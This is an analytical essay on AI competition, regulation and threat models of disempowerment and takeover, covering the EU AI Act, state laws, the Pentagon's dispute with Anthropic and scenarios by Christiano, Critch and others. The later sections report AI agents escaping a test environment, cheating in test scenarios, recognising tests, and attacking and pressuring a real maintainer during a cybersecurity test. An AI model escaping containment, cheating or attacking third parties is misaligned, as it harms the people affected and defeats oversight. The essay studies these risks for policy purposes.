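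Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead also speeds up the field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this its main objection. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He adds that a company in second place can still set an example, as Amodei also says. Amodei's answer is that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and can become very small if they make the right choices. They therefore disagree largely about whether the best safety practices are good enough. If today's best methods would be enough for much more capable models, the benefit of spreading them could outweigh the risk from some added speed.

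### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules to suit itself instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Large companies can often afford rules that small ones cannot. A $5 million audit would take a tenth of the revenue of a startup that earns $50 million a year, but less than a two-thousandth of what Anthropic earned in one quarter of 2026. An agreement to slow down could also preserve the leading companies' positions, and competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

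Anthropic replies that rules should fall mainly on companies like itself. It says in its policy that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and the California law it supported in 2025 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This answers the complaint about startups better than the complaint about the leaders. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what a critic of cartels would worry about. He wants the government involved partly because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Public supervision would also make it harder for companies to use a safety agreement to raise prices or keep out competitors.

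Safety announcements can also be good for business. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes the rise and the company's growing trouble with its former allies in the safety community. One morning's trading is poor evidence of what investors think about a delay. OpenAI talked of slowing down while it was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so a slower pace may have been convenient.

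A company's warnings can be true and its safeguards can work even if its motives are selfish. If investors and customers do reward caution, it should last longer, because the company would not be sacrificing anything. The greater danger is that a company will choose only the kinds of restraint that suit it and overstate what they amount to. Outside evaluators can help check for this. When Anthropic is ready to start pretraining its next model, METR could compare Anthropic's finished security work with the standard the company set in November, and report whether Anthropic waited until it had met that standard.

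## Governments as regulators and as competitors, 2023 to 2026

METR can report whether Anthropic waits before training its next model, but it cannot make the company wait. A government could, if it had an institution strong enough to do so. People who call AI risk systemic often blame "weak institutions", a phrase that is hard to test until someone says what a strong one would have. Five things can be checked:

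1. Legal authority: can it order a developer to change, delay or withdraw a model, and punish a refusal?
2. Technical staff: does it employ enough people who can test a frontier model themselves?
3. Access: can it examine a model without the developer's permission?
4. Independence: can it rule against the companies it supervises, and against politicians who want those companies to win?
5. Speed: can it act in the few months between one model and the next?

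The main laws and testing bodies differ most on the first.

| | Main powers | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Demand documents, test models, order changes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Require published safety plans and incident reports | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
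| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models by agreement | None | Announced November 2023, under another name |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models by agreement | None | November 2023, under another name |

### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate these developers, order corrections and impose fines only since 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It can also obtain access to models for evaluation, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, and require a developer to take a model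 off the market, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of real enforcement"). Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act describes its duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Under the code's safety chapter, a company sets its own risk thresholds, tests its models against them and reports serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show its compliance with the Act another way.

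Staffing is the AI Office's weaker point. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the total at more than 140, but most of them do other work. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that enforce the rules, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office had also struggled to fill senior posts, though it now has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University.

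A right of access helps only if the office knows when to use it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets businesses that build on a model report its developer.

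More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021 and the first day it could fine a model developer. ChatGPT appeared partway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that had hardly considered them. The AI Office then moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents model developers, had found the office very cooperative before that date.

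The AI Office's independence is harder to judge, because the office belongs to the Commission, which also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry. A panel of 60 outside experts gives it advice that does not come from the companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. National authorities, which share enforcement of the Act's other rules, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but this does not affect the office's powers over general-purpose models.

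### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 relies on disclosure. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and send the office a summary every three months of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

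This law does not let the state government test a model or stop a release. The company writes the plan it must follow, and may loosen it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In February, the law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. A loss of control counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured, so the break-in at Hugging Face may not have qualified on that ground.

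New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours and sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The stronger version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Lawmakers dropped the ban and cut the top fine to $3 million to get the governor's agreement.

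Both laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Testing by permission

Early in 2025 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted over 150 staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and about 85 at the EU's AI Office, of whom only about 30 were working on the AI Act. The British institute has tested frontier models since 2023, often before release. But it has no legal right to access them, and a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

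The American body, part of the Commerce Department, has the same weakness. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, but developers can decline. The centre's independence is also doubtful, because when the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, it added the job of protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

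Voluntary testing still has some value, since a developer may want to know about a fault, particularly one that could embarrass it later. It works worst for developers that expect bad results, because they have the most reason to refuse.

### What a binding rule changes

In the earlier example of two firms, a pledge to take care does not change the payoffs, so each firm still gains by breaking it. Suppose a law imposes a fine f on a hasty firm, and the regulator catches such a firm with probability q. If its rival takes care, a firm's expected payoff is 4 − qf for hurrying and 3 for taking care. If its rival hurries, the payoffs are 1 − qf and 0. Once qf is more than 1, taking care is better whatever the rival does. Each firm also knows that its rival faces the same fine, so it has less reason to fear being the only careful one.

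Real fines may be too small to deter a company from launching a model early. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $46 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would then be about $1.4 billion, whereas California's $1 million is what the company takes in every 11 minutes. If launching a month early were worth $500 million (an invented figure), the European fine would deter the company only if it expected more than about a 36% chance of paying the maximum. Being forced to withdraw the model could be a stronger deterrent, because the company would lose the lead it gained by launching early.

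In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that disclosure laws like California's are no longer enough. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Amodei runs a company that such a law would govern, but his proposal addresses a weakness Gan identified in the White House Accord, which is that its audits cannot stop a launch.

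A binding rule can still fail if the industry captures the regulator. A regulator without enough experts may come to depend on the industry's, as happened when Boeing's own employees certified the 737 MAX. Amodei would allow licensed private organisations to do the testing, but if developers could choose and pay the testers, the testers might be as lenient as the rating agencies were before 2008. Some companies may also benefit from the rules. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the large American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

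Developers can also evade a law by training a model just below its threshold, or by keeping a dangerous model for internal use if the law covers only products.

The EU's rules apply to any company that supplies the European market, even if the company moves abroad. A company can avoid the rules by leaving that market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation, but this did not make the models safer for people elsewhere.

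### The Pentagon as a customer

Governments also buy AI, and a large customer can push a developer to be less cautious. The clearest example is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which rests on mostly undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance. These limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

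On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military, or might invoke a law to force it to comply. He also told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

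Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and the results so far conflict. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She struck down the government-wide ban, Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and one of the designations.

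On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority considered it reasonable given Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

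The Pentagon's position has some merit. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight, and a commander cannot rely on a system that its supplier might restrict during an operation. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she found the punishment beyond that unlawful.

Hegseth's remark about other vendors is unusually direct evidence of competition working against a safeguard, because the customer himself cited the existence of rivals as a reason to drop it. Anthropic has kept the safeguard even though rivals were free to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Its refusal to give in counts against the prediction that unilateral restraint will not last. However, the safeguard limited how the models could be used and did not require Anthropic to develop them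 any more slowly.

### The case for outpacing China

American politicians often cite China when explaining why they oppose stricter AI rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that "we'll lose the race to China" if Congress were to "hyper-regulate" AI, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. A few days after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He called fears about AI a hoax and refused to cooperate with China on the technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

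Trump's government took a less absolute position than he did. KSL also reported that it had agreed with China to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. But in November, at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi's call is weak evidence of Chinese restraint, since a country that is behind has an interest in asking the one ahead to slow down.

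Trump's argument is also hard to reconcile with the race models. He says that the United States leads "by a lot", but in the 2013 model, a leader with a large and public lead can take more care and still stay ahead. Such a lead would be a reason to accept more safety rules, while a small lead would make the argument for hurrying stronger.

### A story that makes itself true

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race existed. A government that hears a rival promise to dominate AI may decide it has to hurry, which then confirms the rival's fears. Such talk also makes cooperation look naive or disloyal. They recommended that governments and researchers describe AI as a shared project with shared risks.

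The two-firm example shows how this could work. In the version where haste damages a firm's reputation, each firm takes care only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Two governments that each put that chance at 60% would both take care. If hostile speeches lowered their estimates to 40%, both would hurry, even though neither country's technology or interests had changed.

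In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that prominent Americans had described China as racing to build AI that could match or surpass people at almost everything, despite little evidence that its government had made this a goal. In the late 1950s, Americans had similarly believed in a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

The usual reply is that the race is real now, however it began, and that a country that slows down alone will hand the lead to someone worse. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He fears that an authoritarian government with the best AI could make its repression permanent, so he wants democracies to share advanced chips with one another and deny them to China. Such controls could lengthen the American lead and thus allow more time for safety work, but they could also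 persuade China that it is in a race it must not lose.

The reply is a good argument against a long halt by one country, but a poor one against talks, because negotiators can discuss how to verify an agreement without slowing anything down. An offer that includes inspections would also reveal more about China's intentions than speeches do. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) observes that each country sees the other as the problem. One would expect this whether the danger is real or each country has merely convinced itself that it is. Records of how much computing power China's government has set aside for the most advanced training runs, and why, would help show which explanation is right.

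### What is pending

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas might produce the internal messages about launch dates and shortened tests that companies have so far kept private. Legislation is less certain, because Trump can veto it. Senate talks on a bipartisan bill stalled before the election, though Ted Cruz, one of the Republicans involved, hoped to resume them afterwards. A far more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI down.

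On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an agreement between governments in 2027, called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, so the AI Security Institute will probably continue to need developers' permission to test their models for some time.

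The compact does not yet have a text, inspectors or penalties. The G20 includes both the United States and China and works by consensus, so Britain will need the agreement of a president who rejected global AI rules eleven days before Burnham's announcement.

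## Whether the model or the system decides, 2019 to 2026

An agreement like the Manchester Compact might give developers more time, but whether that would prevent a catastrophe depends on where the danger comes from. Some researchers describe disasters that better models alone would not prevent, because they could happen even if every model did what its owner asked. Others expect disaster from any developer that uses present methods, however careful, so ending the race between developers would not be enough.

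### When only the numbers improve

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described how people could lose control of society without a sudden rebellion by AI. He started from the fact that machine learning is best at goals people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and increasing people's wealth on paper is easier to measure than increasing their control over resources.

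The scenario develops gradually:

1. Companies and governments give AI systems measurable targets that stand in for what people want, such as profit or fewer complaints about the police.
2. At first, meeting the targets mostly does make life better.
3. As the systems try more strategies, they find ones that improve the number without improving anything else. Companies make their profits by manipulating customers, and the police reduce complaints by suppressing them.
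4. People notice, correct the targets and ban the worst methods.
5. Society eventually becomes too complicated for people to make these corrections, so they give that job to AI systems too, which again pursue something measurable.

Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a while. Reformers would push for change, but mostly in the wrong places. A country that slowed down sharply would fall behind economically and militarily, so competition does most of its damage late in this scenario, by making it harder for anyone to get out.

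The ChatGPT update that flattered its users went through the scenario's first four steps on a small scale. Thumbs-up ratings were the measurable target, and OpenAI corrected the problem by withdrawing the update. This kind of correction still worked in 2025, at least for a fault that users could see, but it would have to stop working for the scenario to become a catastrophe.

It is debatable whether any model misbehaves in this scenario. Christiano presented it as a result of failing to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. A company that asks for profit and gets manipulation may not have got what it wanted, even though the model did what it was asked. The no-fault claim is that catastrophe is possible even if every model behaves as specified, and the scenario supports it only if pursuing the stated target counts as correct behaviour.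 In the comments on the essay, Christiano added that a takeover by machines would probably follow soon afterwards, perhaps in about a year. The first scenario describes the last period in which people could still have prevented that takeover.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, put competition at the centre. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, tells a story about companies that automate their management:

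1. Software becomes good enough to run a company's staff and recommend more profitable decisions. Companies that do not use it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade mostly with one another, because they can negotiate faster than people. With robotic factories, they eventually need nothing from companies outside this "production web".
3. They replace their workers, with generous retirement packages, and sell huge quantities of cheap goods. American competition law judges companies largely by their effect on consumers, so regulators have little to object to.
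4. The companies stop using banks run by people, which leaves auditors without payment records to follow.
5. By the time people are certain that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on those companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes who does what, but all the versions end the same way. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and boom economically. Stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

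Critch compares the production web to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than persuading one person to stay away. The production web therefore meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk, because the danger would remain if one company behaved differently.

Critch still considered the models important. Developers could give AI systems a strong preference against harming humanity, and governments could reduce the pressure to produce. Critch considered both kinds of measure valuable and "arguably necessary".

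The last step of Critch's story, in which people run out of oxygen, is the hardest to believe, because an AI that serves its company's shareholders should not let them suffocate. In the story, the systems' real objectives are whatever training for productive business happened to leave in them, which sounds like a fault in the models. Without that fault, the story would end the same way only if competition were so fierce that owners who saw the danger still could not intervene without falling behind.

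How plausible this story is depends on how much supervision slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one has people check its important decisions. If checking cuts its growth from 10% a year to 9%, it will still be 91% as large as its rival after ten years. But if AI lets the rival double in size every year and checking limits the careful company to 50% growth a year, the careful company will be less than 6% as large after ten years. The story is much more plausible in the second case. Ways to supervise AI that slow companies less would make it less plausible, so technical research can help even with a danger caused by competition.

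### Losing the influence that comes from being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gave a more general reason why institutions might stop serving people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers, which gives ordinary people some influence even when nobody consults them. If AI could do all of this work more cheaply, much of that influence would disappear.

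People would lose their wages and their part in business decisions. Governments that no longer relied on their citizens' labour would have less reason to represent them. Some states that live on oil revenue, and so hardly need to tax anyone, already show a milder form of this problem. Cultural ideas that made people unable to work or raise children have tended to die out with their followers, but a society run by machines could keep spreading them.

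Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Companies can use their wealth to influence laws, and governments can use AI to shape what citizens believe and therefore what they demand. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this process, and that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales, considers how several more familiar harms might combine. Bales begins by assuming that power stays spread among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. These assumptions rule out the usual story of a sudden takeover, at least to begin with. In this scenario, AI still causes harm through cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and easier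 access to biological weapons.

Bales argues that these harms together could be much worse than the sum of each one alone, because some of them weaken society's ability to deal with the rest:

- Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which weakens governments.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and public patience.
- Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so those with the most power may see the least reason to act.
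- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

Suppose a country has 100 emergency teams. A cyberattack needs 70 of them and an epidemic needs 60. The country can handle either one alone, but if both happen at once it is 30 teams short. Britain had milder versions of both, but about three years apart. The 2017 WannaCry cyberattack cost its health service £92 million, and Covid left hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.

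A weakened society might then let a small group take almost all power, or hand so many decisions to AI that nobody is in control. It would also be easier for a power-seeking AI to defeat. This last possibility connects the two sides of the debate, because how capable or ambitious a model must be to take over depends partly on the condition of society.

Bales tries to show only that this is plausible enough to investigate. Bales deliberately sets aside ways AI might help, such as improving defences against hackers, and mentions that a dramatic accident could lead to rules that prevent other harms. The paper therefore gives little idea of how likely such a catastrophe is.

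Widespread harm also falls far short of permanent catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step between them needs its own evidence. Handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people if they can still take those decisions back. An argument that AI would cause extinction must also explain why people scattered across the world, in very different circumstances, would all die. The gradual scenarios are much better at explaining how people could lose influence than why everyone would die.

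### Would honest AI warn people in time?

If AI systems are honest and try to help, somebody will presumably ask one of them where current trends are leading. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, develops this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that if the few dozen people who control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China had truthful and extremely capable advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose power. They would have strong selfish reasons to prevent it, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish a rival who broke an agreement.

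Davidson disputes the economic argument as well, expecting that if AI does all the work, the income will go to the people who own it. Even if AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, governments could tax away more than half. Davidson guessed that a future in which everyone lost power despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

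Carl Shulman had made a related point in the comments on Christiano's essay, arguing that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it at once to build better-aligned AI and to undo much of the manipulation that came from maximising clicks. If they could no longer do that, things would keep getting worse until they had almost no control. Shulman therefore expected one extreme or the other rather than a long decline in between.

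One reply is that people may not want to hear the warning. Davidson sketches how this could happen in a world with about 20 frontier companies and several competing blocs of countries. In this scenario, customers choose faulty models because they prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. Those who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it, such as that it does not matter what happens in 20 years. Honest AI remains on sale, but most people dismiss its warnings as biased, and the few who listen own a shrinking share of the economy.

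A warning also leaves the incentives unchanged. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies warned publicly about the speed of development, and the pauses that followed lasted weeks or a few months. They lacked assurance that their rivals would slow down too, more than they lacked information about the danger. AI might help provide that assurance, for instance by checking a rival's training records without revealing the rival's secrets. So the objection is stronger if AI can help people verify agreements than if it can only give advice.

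Davidson's objection seems strong against the idea that everyone would lose power, including presidents and chief executives, but it offers much less reassurance to everyone else. Davidson accepts that a small elite could end up with nearly all the power through market forces alone, without ever planning to seize it. Bales counts that outcome as an existential catastrophe if it lasts.

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts the gradual scenarios for a different reason. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, as if nobody would organise against losing their work and influence. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Fear of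 advanced AI could likewise cause a political upheaval before the technology arrives.

This criticism applies less to Christiano, who expected demands for reform but thought they would be badly aimed. It also makes the future harder to predict, but not necessarily safer, because opposition might stop the decline or might turn into a conflict in which each side wants more powerful AI.

### If nobody raced

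Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the main problem is how developers make AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will lose control of it, even without competition.

Training adjusts billions of numbers in a modern AI model until it performs well, and nobody can reliably read the model's goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training on difficult tasks to produce systems that pursue goals persistently, but not necessarily the goals their developers intended. Evolution, for example, favoured ancestors who left more descendants, which helped give people a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy this taste without providing calories. A superintelligent system with similarly unexpected goals would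 have uses for the resources people need and would be able to take them.

Trial and error would not solve this, they argue, because a method that works on a weak system can fail on one strong enough to resist correction, and developers would find out only when it was too late to try again.

Competition still matters in this argument because it helps explain why executives who say the technology could kill everyone keep building it, and why it would not be enough for one company or country to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban, with monitoring of anyone who has more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. But a single world project using the same methods would fail too. A slower pace would help only if people used the time to find much better methods, or kept the ban in place until they had.

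The 2013 race model shows why this disagreement matters. It assumes that a team that takes every precaution is certain to succeed. Suppose instead that full care works only with probability m, so that a team with safety level s succeeds with probability s × m. Two bitter rivals with no information about their capabilities still choose a safety level of 0.5, because m reduces the value of every safe victory in the same proportion.

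| Chance that full care works (m) | Risk when two bitter rivals race | Risk when the builder takes full care | Risk removed by ending the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 52.5% | 5% | 47.5 points |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 5% | 97.5% | 95% | 2.5 points |

The race causes most of the danger if careful developers would nearly always succeed, but if even careful developers would nearly always fail, ending the race achieves little unless it also stops them from building the system. In the model, teams cannot stay out. If they could, a team that believed m was low would have a strong reason to do so.

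Nobody knows the value of m. Yudkowsky and Soares put it close to zero for superintelligence. Their comparison with evolution only partly supports this, because developers can test, inspect and retrain a model, whereas evolution could not inspect a brain. Christiano also worried about systems that would behave well in training as a way to gain influence. He thought it very plausible that such systems would appear by default, but less likely that they would appear almost every time if developers tried seriously to prevent them. On that view, anything that makes developers less careful increases the risk.

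### Does context still decide?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that developers cannot make AI safe mainly by changing the model. They compared a model that nobody could misuse to a computer that nobody could use for bad purposes. They would put most defences outside the model. Email providers can block phishing messages, and browsers can warn about malicious pages, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

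Narayanan and Kapoor's longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) applies this thinking to catastrophe. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from a new technology. They also distinguish capability from power, since even a very capable system can do only what its permissions and connections allow. People can limit its access, monitor it, audit its work and set it to shut down when something goes wrong. They think regulators should deal with reckless competition industry by industry, and consider a catastrophe from misaligned AI too speculative to build policy around.

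Self-driving cars give their view some support. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, about a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In that business, serious accidents hurt the companies that had them. But the accidents happened in public and an investigator could trace each one to a single car, which may not be true of an AI system's worst failures.

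More capable agents weaken the argument that safety depends on the system rather than the model. A model can write a phishing email without access to the page it links to, but an agent that spends hours on a task may encounter information about who will be affected, so its own judgement becomes one of the safeguards.

Agents can also interfere with the safeguards around them. Limits on access work well as a separate layer of defence if the model cannot get past them. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026, so the strength of that layer depended on what the models could do and would try. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that the environment was badly built and that stronger agents need stronger containment. That is probably good advice, but to follow it, engineers have to study the model to decide how strong the containment should be.

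### Different models in the same tests

If context decided everything, different models would behave alike in the same situation. They do not. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, reports these results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record, launched in early December, of its own tests of how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
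| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Since the models faced the same scenarios, this is good evidence that the tendency to cheat depends on the model, and that customers can reduce their risk by choosing a different one. It is also some evidence that present methods give developers at least some influence over how their models behave, although Yudkowsky and Soares would say that good behaviour in today's models reveals little about how a superintelligence would behave.

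The results do not show why the models differ. One developer may have had more time, a larger safety team or better training data, while another may have decided that customers cared more about price. Google made both the model that cheated in 8.0% of runs and the one that cheated in 62.8%, so a company's general culture or its rivals cannot be the whole explanation. But a decision to spend less on the safety of a cheaper model would still be a systemic cause. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the developers' training records, or an experiment in which one developer trained similar models with different amounts of time for safety work.

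A model's cheating rate also does not determine how much harm it does in use. As with the two firms that used the same model, review can outweigh a large difference in rates. If reviewers caught 99% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating, 0.63% of its runs would still contain undetected cheating, slightly less than GPT-6.2 Astra's rate without review.

### A test that reached a real person

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model attacked a real software project outside the test and pressured its maintainer, but that no harm resulted. Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), notes that internet access was enabled during the test and the safeguards against hacking were disabled.

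Both the model and the set-up contributed. Either a model that refused to attack strangers or a sealed environment would have prevented the attack.

The institute's study makes it harder to excuse the model. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked no less often, even though its answers to separate questions often described attacking as harmful. Unlike the model in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, which lacks the information to recognise misuse, this model had the information it needed. In its review, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

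The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also identified the situation as a test more often. The models may have become more trustworthy or better at recognizing tests, and the same uncertainty applies to any low rate of harmful behavior in a test.

Competition does not directly explain the set-up, because the institute is a government body. Competition might have affected how Anthropic trained the model, but the incident provides no evidence about that.

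### Why nobody can divide the blame

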